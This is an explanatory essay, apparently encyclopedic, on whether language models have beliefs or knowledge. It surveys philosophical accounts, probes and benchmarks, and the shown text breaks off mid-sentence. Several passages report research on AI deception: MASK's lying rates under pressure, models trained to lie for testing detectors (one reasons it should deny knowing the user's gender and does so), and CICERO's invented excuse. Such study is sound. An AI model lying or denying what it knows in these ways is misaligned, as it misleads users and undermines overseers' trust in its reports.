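# What it means for a language model to believe something: competing definitions and the instrumental account

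## Belief, knowledge and how a language model works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people describe them in words they normally use for each other, saying that a chatbot knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or believes something false about a living politician. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true, and about what would make them true. The second question has to be addressed first, because nobody can check whether a chatbot has beliefs without some idea of what to look for.

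### Propositions, beliefs and credences

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a usage in which believing something means taking it to be true, and the word doesn't imply doubt or long reflection. For example, people believe that they have heads, even while they are thinking about something else.

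A person believes a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "La tour Eiffel est à Paris" are different sentences that express the same proposition, which one person may believe and another may doubt. The distinction between sentences and propositions needs some care with a language model, which takes in and produces text. It is an open question whether anything inside the model corresponds to the proposition.

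Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief given as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One standard way to determine the number uses bets. If someone would pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, their credence that the restaurant is open is 0.75. Most people's credence that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is very close to 1.

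A well-known puzzle about lotteries makes it hard to define belief as high credence. Someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. A test that infers belief from a number has to pick a threshold, and these examples suggest that no threshold will classify every case correctly.

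### Knowledge

People can believe something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but they can only know what is true. Speakers do sometimes say "knew" about something that turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of spectators who "knew" that the home team would lose, until it won in the final seconds. Most philosophers who study knowledge treat that use as exaggeration.

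On the usual view, true belief is not enough for knowledge either. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, he made a lucky guess and did not know. The traditional definition therefore adds that the belief must be justified, meaning that adequate evidence supports it. But even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who see a mirage, walk towards it for water, and happen to find water under a rock there. They had a decent reason for their belief, but it was true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many revisions to the definition and none is generally accepted, so it is safest to say that knowledge is true belief that also meets some further condition.

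"Know" may also have a looser sense. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count those who answer "Vienna" without asking how they came by the answer. Much talk about what chatbots know uses the word in this sense. But the teacher assumes that a student who answers "Vienna" believes that Vienna is the capital. That is a fair assumption about students, but whether a chatbot believes its answers is the point in dispute. A few philosophers hold that knowledge without belief is possible, but for most, saying that a chatbot knows where the Eiffel Tower is implies that it believes something.

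### From text prediction to chatbots and agents

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes the text so far, called the context, and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the book's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the probabilities include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, repeating these steps hundreds of times to produce a page.

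The 0.44 measures how likely the word "all" is to come next in text of this sort. It is not a credence, because there is no proposition here to be 44 per cent sure of. Even after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model may give some of the probability to "France" or "the", which expresses no doubt that the tower is in Paris. Finding a model's credence in a proposition therefore requires a less direct method.

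The model computes these probabilities in a very long calculation that uses fixed numbers called parameters, most of which are known as weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. During this first training, called pretraining, the computer goes through the text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A model will do better at continuing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if its weights somehow register that the author is Virginia Woolf, so it can learn facts without anyone presenting them to it as facts. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same process can also teach a model to continue "The professor said that" with "he". Pretraining raises the probability of whatever tends to come next in the text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that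 people write them.

Pretraining produces a bare model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token. It can still answer questions, because its training text contained many questions followed by answers. Given the prompt "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", it will assign a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". It will continue a fairy tale or a conspiracy theory just as well.

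Developers turn a bare model into a chatbot by training it further. They first train it on questions, commands and conversations, each paired with a suitable response, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning. Later stages push the model towards responses that people prefer, and often towards writing out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The model's basic operation stays the same after this training. When a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, the model receives a text that begins with an instruction from the developer, such as to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, followed by the user's question. This instruction is called the system prompt, and users normally do not see it.

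An agent is a language model with tools that let it do things like search the web, run code or book a hotel. The model still only produces tokens, but a surrounding program checks its output for commands in an agreed format, carries them out and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from there.

### Weights and context

A chatbot's answer about the Eiffel Tower can draw on both the model's weights and its context. Training fixes the weights, which are the same in every conversation. The context consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in and, for an agent, the results its tools have returned. Prompting a model changes the context and the activity in the network, but not the weights.

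Suppose a user gives a chatbot an invented news story saying that engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, then asks where the tower is. The chatbot may well answer "Rome", even though its weights haven't changed. Does it now believe that the tower is in Rome, or is it following the document, or playing along with what it treats as a story?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried something similar with Google's Gemini. They told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. It kept answering as Qwen under ordinary questioning, and they found it very hard to get it to stop. A prompt that told it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They also tested system prompts that cast the model as a character in a dramatic scene. In those cases, a single message telling it that it could stop roleplaying and asking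 about itself almost always got it to say it was Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt changed what the model believed about its own identity, while the dramatic ones probably did not. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on treating persistence under questioning as a mark of belief, which someone with another definition of belief need not accept.

### Four definitions

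In November 2024 a few AI safety researchers met to discuss whether language models have beliefs, and they set three definitions side by side:

- A system believes a proposition if it contains an explicit representation of that proposition as true.
- A system believes a proposition if it behaves consistently with something that believes it.
- A system believes a proposition if ascribing the belief to it is the best predictive explanation of the system.

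A simpler rival is the one most people use without thinking: a system believes whatever it confidently answers when someone asks.

Philosophers had versions of these three accounts of belief long before chatbots existed. The first is the representational account, and researchers who use it examine the inside of the network, often with small classifiers called probes. The second is the dispositional account, which defines belief by what the system is inclined to do. The third is the instrumental account, which is related to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

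The four definitions of belief usually agree about people, so we rarely have to choose between them. A woman who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will say so if asked and will go to Paris if she wants to see it. Her behaviour is easy to predict from that belief, and presumably something in her brain stores the fact. The definitions may disagree about a bare model, which can correctly complete the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in" but cannot travel.

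### Lies and mistakes

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The statement is false, but the chatbot may not have lied. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. If George believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and tells Hillary so, he is not lying, even if there are no such weapons. A lie can also be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there.

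Intention matters too, which is why an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying. But when a liar and a mistaken speaker both say something false and both want their listener to accept it, they differ in whether they believe it. A test of whether a chatbot is honest therefore needs some account of what the chatbot believes, and any flaw in that account will also be a flaw in the test.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts this into practice with 1,500 test cases. The researchers give a model a reason to say something false, and separately ask it about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A consistent neutral answer counts as the model's belief, and a model whose neutral answers conflict counts as having none. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief,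 while a false belief counts only as inaccuracy.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of cases and Grok 2 in 63 per cent.

All of these honesty figures depend on how belief is defined. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and would therefore also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. This is close to a dispositional account, but they measure only whether the model's answers agree. Smith and colleagues also doubt that every contradiction in MASK is a lie. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the style of a thriller, describing the agent's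 ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, and assured the President that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it could equally be fiction that the user had asked for.

The problem gets worse when researchers train a model to say false things to test a lie detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to say so by reflex. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of such models built by other researchers and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If the models lacked those beliefs, a detector that failed on them may have had no lies to detect.

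They then trained 13 models and checked the hidden belief in the chain of thought. One of these models treats every user as female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine word forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then does so. On these 13 models, two existing detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50 in balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. A new probe reached 0.65. A second language model that read the chain of thought scored highest, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs show up there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection.

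One option is to define deception without referring to the model's beliefs. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in people as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs itself. Their examples include CICERO, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*, which explained a ten-minute absence by telling another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This definition may well be enough for a regulator worried about harm to users. But it applies to patterns of behaviour, so it can't be used to tell whether a single false statement, such as a chatbot telling a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, was a lie or a mistake.

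## Does a chatbot know where the Eiffel Tower is?

The AI safety researchers who met in November 2024 tested their definitions of belief on a single proposition, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They asked whether the tower itself, a bare model and an agent each believed it.

### The tower, the model and the agent

The tower carries the information that it is in Paris, because its position is what makes the proposition true. It obviously believes nothing.

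A capable bare model has the information too, since it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". One participant argued that the model cannot have a belief because it cannot act on the information. Another thought that completing the sentence correctly was enough for some kind of belief.

The agent can control its user's laptop. When the user asks for a trip to the Eiffel Tower, it books travel to Paris and a hotel there. Everyone agreed that this agent believes the tower is in Paris.

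Unlike the tower, the model can be wrong about where the tower is. If engineers moved the tower to Rome, the tower would immediately carry the information that it is in Rome, while a model trained before the move would keep producing "Paris". But being able to be wrong isn't enough for belief, because an old guidebook would be wrong in the same way, and nobody thinks guidebooks have beliefs.

The agent could run on exactly the same weights as the bare model and differ only in the effect of its output. If the agent has a belief and the bare model has none, an engineer can give a system a belief about Paris by connecting it to a booking site, without adding any information about Paris. This strange result suggests that either the bare model already had something close to a belief, or the participants agreed too easily that the agent had one.

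There is some reason to suspect the latter. A travel website also offers hotels in Paris to anyone who searches for "Eiffel Tower", because its database links the landmark to the city, but few people would say the website believes anything. An agent can use the same information in many more ways, such as choosing an airport, telling the traveller to bring euros, and objecting if they plan to see the tower while in Rome. The participants were probably responding to this flexibility as much as to the booking.

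An ordinary chatbot falls between the bare model and the agent. It can point out the mistake about Rome, but it can't book the hotel. Most philosophical arguments about what language models know are about these chatbots or the bare models inside them.

### Predicting words and knowing facts

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, agrees with the participant who denied that a bare model has beliefs, but for a different reason. Suppose someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it returns "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, they have really asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text. They ask the same kind of question when they enter "Twinkle twinkle" and get "little star", or enter a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed and get "the Shire". A human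 reader knows that Armstrong was a real man and the Shire is a fictional place, but the model's task is the same in every case.

Shanahan allows that a model knows which words tend to follow which, but says that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. A model may know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that anyone knows that twinkle twinkle little. He doesn't object to saying that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

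Shanahan thinks turning the model into a chatbot makes little difference to this. He imagines a controversial politician called Boris Frump. A bare model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. After training on human raters' preferences, it might say "well-known politician" instead. In his view, the model is still predicting likely words, and the training has only shifted its predictions towards words the raters would approve of.

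He leaves open the possibility that an AI system could have beliefs. He considers it a category mistake to say that the bare model has them, but thinks it makes sense to ask whether the whole system around it does. His main requirement is that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. A simple question-answering program cannot do this. A system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and edited its model to match would have a better claim to having beliefs, as would one that guessed what was in a picture, checked its guesses and retrained itself on the results.

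Shanahan is cautious even about robots. He discusses SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model proposes steps, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge whether each step is possible. If the robot says it can fetch a cup and then does so, its user may naturally say the robot knew there was a cup. Shanahan thinks a wise engineer might still hesitate to say it really understood the situation, especially if it can do only a few simple things in a controlled environment.

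Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that the task a system is trained to do does not determine how the system does it. An investor who cares only about profits still needs beliefs about how companies will perform, because those beliefs help her make money. In the same way, keeping track of what is true might help a model predict the next token.

Levinstein and Herrmann support this with a comparison to evolution. Many philosophers think natural selection favours accurate beliefs because they are useful, and Levinstein and Herrmann quote W. V. Quine's remark that creatures which keep drawing the wrong conclusions tend to die before reproducing. Natural selection produced animals with true beliefs even though it doesn't reward true beliefs as such. Training may do something similar to a language model, since registering facts helps it predict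 text.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that much popular writing about AI makes the same mistake when it infers that a chatbot *just* predicts text from the fact that it predicts text. They point out that a van Gogh painting is not just pigments in oil, even though it consists of them. Some sceptics might add that text prediction fully explains everything a chatbot does, but they answer that nobody has shown this. A sceptic who leaves understanding and answering questions off the list of things to explain is assuming the conclusion.

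This reply defeats part of Shanahan's argument. He writes that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to whether its sentences are true, but that doesn't follow from the fact that the model's task is to predict words. However, the comparison with evolution shows only that a model could have beliefs. Evolution also produced grass, which reproduces successfully without believing anything. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this point, and cite theoretical work on conditions in which selection doesn't favor accurate beliefs, or any beliefs. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

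The comparison has another weakness, which they do not discuss. An animal that is wrong about where the water is will go thirsty, no matter what other animals think. Pretraining favours the truth only to the extent that people write it. Almost everyone who writes about the Eiffel Tower puts it in Paris, so the difference hardly matters here, but it may matter a great deal for a proposition about a politician or a disease.

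Shanahan also has a premise that the investor and animal examples do not address. He considers the possibility that training produces mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, and answers that a bare model still has no external reality against which to check its words. A system that learned from text without prediction would have the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that they have not fully answered this objection. They suggest finding out which hidden variables a model uses to make its predictions, and whether any of these amount to a model of the world.

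They do reject his requirement that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, they add that language models could meet the requirement anyway, because their weights change during training and a finished model can take in new information from its context. Changes from context are temporary, but that seems a weak reason to dismiss them, since a person with severe amnesia can still change their mind during a conversation.

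We can credit a model with knowledge without settling any of this. In *From Task Structures to World Models*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by the abilities a model gains by using next-word generation as an instrument. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" of people, and ask how far a language model's abilities draw on a structured model of the world. In their sense a chatbot clearly knows where the Eiffel Tower is, because it can answer questions about it, translate the answer and plan a day around it. Their use of "instrumental" has little to do with the instrumental account of belief, where the instrument is the ascription of a belief.

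### Whether text alone can be about Paris

Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, separate the objection that a model has had no contact with the world from the objection that it only predicts words. Philosophers call the first the grounding problem. If the word "Paris" in a chatbot's output does not refer to the city, it is hard to see how the chatbot could believe anything about it, however reliable its answers are.

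Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in. It is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. But it has never seen the things they talk about, and could not pick them out if it did. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text is in the same position and has learned the form of the language without its meaning.

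Many philosophers of language think a speaker can refer to something without having had direct contact with it. Cappelen and Dever have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can talk and ask questions about them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it to refer to him. Philosophers who think reference depends on facts of this kind, outside the speaker's head, are called externalists. They can say the same about a chatbot, which learned the word "Paris" from text by people who were writing about Paris.

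*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to cultural technologies such as libraries and printing presses. A librarian believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while a library only contains that information. This comparison may explain how a chatbot's words get their meaning without showing that the chatbot has beliefs.

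Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the comparison with libraries. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although no one intended to make them. Their meaning is derivative, because it comes from the words that the biographer wrote. A chatbot, however, writes sentences that no one has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can have derivative meaning too. They imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with a random one. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful, because the words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the sentence's structure.

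A program that picked each word at random might produce a good sentence by luck. Lederman and Mahowald judge such a sentence meaningless, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of words. They think modern language models are more like the program that swaps names, because models trained on intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If they are right, a chatbot can give a true and meaningful answer about the Eiffel Tower without believing it, so a correct answer is not enough to show that the chatbot has beliefs.

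They then raise a problem for the library view. When they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid and was executed. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. But the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text, because no one there had used it for Robespierre. On a standard theory, a new name refers to something because whoever introduced it intended it to.

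Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a human being could have supplied the intention, and find problems with every candidate. The problem with crediting the person who wrote the prompt is that a program generating prompts at random could produce the same request by chance, and they think the reply would still refer to Robespierre. Crediting the reader is also problematic. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only before wet weather, and the croak happened to sound like "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be a word.

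The problem disappears if the model itself has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least according to interpretationism, on which having such states is a matter of behaving in ways that those states explain well. The evidence seems fairly weak to the extent that it rests on the intuition that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. A defender of the library view could say that the new name has no reference, and that a reader who thinks of Robespierre has solved a puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response, though it means denying that a piece of text that seems meaningful is meaningful.

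### The claim that chatbots' words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go much further and deny that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to unambiguous words, arguing that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something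 about the speaker has to determine which language they are using. The speaker's intention need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak.

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how a language model processes text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and they say it has the same vector for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. They also argue that the model can't tell that its vectors stand for words, since the same kind of network could process protein sequences. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she answers by remembering facts about the subway. They say a model has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens go together.

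Hattiangadi and Schoubye use another example of marks in the sand to explain why chatbots nevertheless seem to make sense. If an ant happened to leave a trail that looked like the sentence about the bat, people would read it automatically, even though the ant had said nothing. Readers do the same with a chatbot's output, pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". They accept that the pretence is useful and that people can learn from it.

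Some of what they say about the inside of a model is wrong. The vector for "bat" is the same in every context only when it enters the network. As Levinstein and Herrmann note in the journal version, the vectors inside a trained model also carry information about the preceding text, so "bat" has a different vector after "cricket" than after "a cave full of". The comparison with Sita is also lopsided. It describes her in terms of what she remembers and the model in terms of arithmetic, but a description of her neurons' activity would not mention the subway either.

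Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against Lederman and Mahowald, based on a thought experiment. Suppose a community speaks English*, a language with the same words and grammar as English but very different meanings, and its members produce exactly the same texts as English speakers. A model trained on those texts would have exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so nothing in the weights can make "Paris" mean Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model is sensitive to the statistics of its training text, which happen to correlate with the text being intelligible.

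An externalist can accept all of this except the conclusion that the model's words are meaningless. Externalists think that what people mean also depends on more than what is in their heads. What Lucy means by "Peano", for example, depends on the history of the name as well. On this view, the model trained on English would refer to Paris, and its twin would refer to whatever "Paris" means in English*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who borrows a name must still intend to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who points out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. So the dispute depends on whether models have intentions, which the theory of reference doesn't answer.

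### Starting from the answer

Cappelen and Dever think this approach has the order of reasoning backwards. When someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers "Madrid", they treat the fact that it answered as an observation that needs no theory of mind. They then argue that answering a question is good evidence of knowing the answer, and that knowing something is good evidence of believing it. By similar steps, they conclude that chatbots are full cognitive agents, with goals and plans as well as beliefs.

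They treat answering questions as strong evidence of knowledge, not as knowledge itself. Similarly, seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In their view, the octopus and similar stories about systems that talk without understanding show only that the evidence could in principle be misleading.

Cappelen and Dever also reverse the grounding argument. People know that they can use "Paris" to talk about Paris, but every theory of how they do it is controversial. If a theory implied that people could not talk about Paris, everyone would reject it. Cappelen and Dever think people should also reject a theory that implies ChatGPT cannot talk about Paris.

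Much depends here on whether people can tell when something has answered them. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at detecting mental states, and note that hundreds of millions have now used ChatGPT. But people developed this skill by dealing with other people and animals, and simple programs can fool them. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot. Someone who talked to it for an hour might be convinced that it had beliefs, but they would be wrong, because a table of stock replies better explains its behaviour, including its mistakes.

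A correct answer is also better evidence of knowledge in a person than in a chatbot. A student who says "Madrid" has usually learned that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A model trained on text that contains the answer might produce it because it has registered the fact or because the words often occur together, and one correct answer isn't enough to tell which. Still, Cappelen and Dever reasonably ask anyone who accepts that Claude answered but denies that it knows anything to explain why it keeps getting the answers right. Word association could plausibly explain a correct answer about the capital of Spain, but it becomes a less plausible explanation as the questions get further from anything in the training text.

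### What tools change

Many of these arguments concern systems that could only talk. Agents are now in routine use, and this makes some of the premises false.

The most obvious objection is that a language model cannot act on its information. This is still true of a model running by itself, but an agent acts on the information in its model's weights whenever it books a hotel. Shanahan's premise that the model has nothing outside itself to check its words against also no longer holds for agents. Suppose an agent looking for a hotel near the Eiffel Tower wrongly starts in Rome. The map it consults shows that the tower is more than a thousand kilometres away, this result goes into its context, and it looks in Paris instead. Shanahan said in 2022 that access to outside sources would strengthen the case for treating the whole system as a believer. His doubts about robots that could do only a few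 simple things do not apply to an agent that can do most of what a person can do with a laptop.

Tool use also creates difficulties for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. "Paris" is ambiguous in the same way as "bat", because there is a Paris in Texas. An agent booking a flight for someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower must choose an airport, and a competent agent will choose one in France. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the airport code is one more meaningless token, produced because of its statistical links with the others. But the passenger will land in France whether or not anyone has pretended that the code meant something. Ersatz meaning explains why a chatbot's text makes sense to its readers, but not why the flight goes to the right place. If the statistics explain that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that the agent intended to book a flight to France, but it is hard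 to say what the agent would have done differently if it had intended to.

Other premises still hold when the model is part of an agent. The probability that the model gives to the word "Paris" is not a credence about where the tower is. The English* example still shows that the weights alone do not determine which city the word refers to. Connecting the model to a booking site does not change this, since in the other community the site would use English* too, but it does give the agent a particular city to deal with. Shanahan's distinction between the model and the system is more useful here, because the case for belief is now much better for the system than for the model by itself.

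His warning about the word "believe" also stands. When people say that someone believes something, they expect much more than one suitable action, and these expectations come from their experience of other people. A woman who has booked a hotel in Paris to see the Eiffel Tower will not say the next day that it is in Rome just because a friend shows her an invented news story, but an agent that has just made the same booking might do so in its next conversation.

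## Belief as a confident and coherent answer

The easiest way to find out whether someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is to ask them. Several definitions of belief for language models use the same approach and infer a model's beliefs from its answers, or from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. These definitions are easy to apply because researchers don't have to examine the network or give the model a task beyond answering questions. They differ mainly in how many answers have to agree before one counts as a belief.

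### Filling in the blank

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced a test called LAMA, which turns facts from a database into sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Germany is __". If a model fills in "Berlin", it counts as knowing the fact. Many later researchers measured knowledge this way.

One problem with this test is that a model can pass it with a single successful wording. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may fill in "Berlin" for one wording but "Hamburg" in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". The model still passes, although it seems to have learned something about a string of words rather than about Germany. A model can also produce the right word by luck. If it wrote "Paris" after the name of any famous tower, it would pass on the Eiffel Tower, and researchers would notice the habit only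 if they also asked about the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

### High confidence and belief+

Fierro and colleagues offer two more careful definitions. On the first, a model believes a proposition if it assigns that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as the tower being in Rome or London. The comparison matters because a model may assign a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

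Their second definition, which they call belief+, has three conditions:

- The model believes the proposition, in the first sense.
- It believes everything that follows logically from the proposition.
- It believes nothing that implies the proposition is false.

The idea that a belief must cohere with other beliefs comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who argues that nobody can have a belief in isolation. Someone who believes a conjecture about prime numbers must also have some beliefs about what prime numbers are. Sartwell thinks this is why a lucky guess is not a belief.

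Belief+ would exclude the model that answers "Hamburg" to the second question about Germany. But if we take the definition literally, nobody has a belief+. In standard logic, every theorem of mathematics follows from any proposition, so a person with a belief+ about the Eiffel Tower would have to believe every theorem, including those that no one has discovered. In practice, researchers have to test a sample of consequences, and the result may depend on which ones they choose. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) takes a more modest approach. It estimates how likely it is that a belief is "structured" from whether the model gets both the fact and some neighbouring facts right.

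### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues also translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions a language model could meet. They asked 105 people to rate statements of these accounts from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). About half described themselves as philosophers and 36 per cent as computer scientists. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

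| Account, and the philosopher it draws on | What a model needs in order to know a proposition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | The proposition is true and the model has a belief+ in it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | The proposition is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for the belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
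| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | The proposition is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | The model believes the proposition, and the belief leads to other relevant and correct beliefs | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

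The survey left out the requirement that a true belief fit with other beliefs, so the philosophers who disagreed may have been rejecting a weaker account than Sartwell's. The "knowledge bank" is also only a loose version of the view of Timothy Williamson, whose main claim is that knowledge can't be analysed into belief plus other ingredients.

The two groups disagreed more clearly about language models. Only 11 per cent of the philosophers said that these models know things now, and 54 per cent said they don't. The computer scientists were split, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent saying no. More people in both groups said that language models could know things in theory, including 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists.

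To show how the accounts work as tests, Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, as the second condition of belief+ requires. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. These two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the third condition, and with it the true-belief account. It passed the justification test because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked. It also passed the prediction test, since believing that mammals don't lay eggs leads to correct answers about nearly all mammals.

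Failing Llama on belief+ seems too harsh. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalization that allows for exceptions, like "birds fly", and many people who know about platypuses would say it. Llama's explanation included the point that platypuses are mammals although they lack some of the usual features. The contradiction appears only if we read the model's answer as a claim about every mammal. Anyone who tests for coherence has to interpret the answers first, and a careless interpretation can create a contradiction that the answers don't contain.

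### From token probabilities to a credence

Saying that a model has "high confidence" in an answer requires a number for that confidence, and the probability of the next token is not a credence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose the Minimal Assent Connection as a way to derive credences from token probabilities. For any proposition p, they ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability that it will say yes.

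The probability of the token "yes" would be too low, for two reasons. The model may agree in other words, such as "yeah" or "indeed", so Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing. They call this total as(p), for assent. The model may also avoid the question, for instance by saying that as an AI it cannot discuss such matters. They therefore add up all the ways of disagreeing as well, call this ds(p), and ignore everything else:

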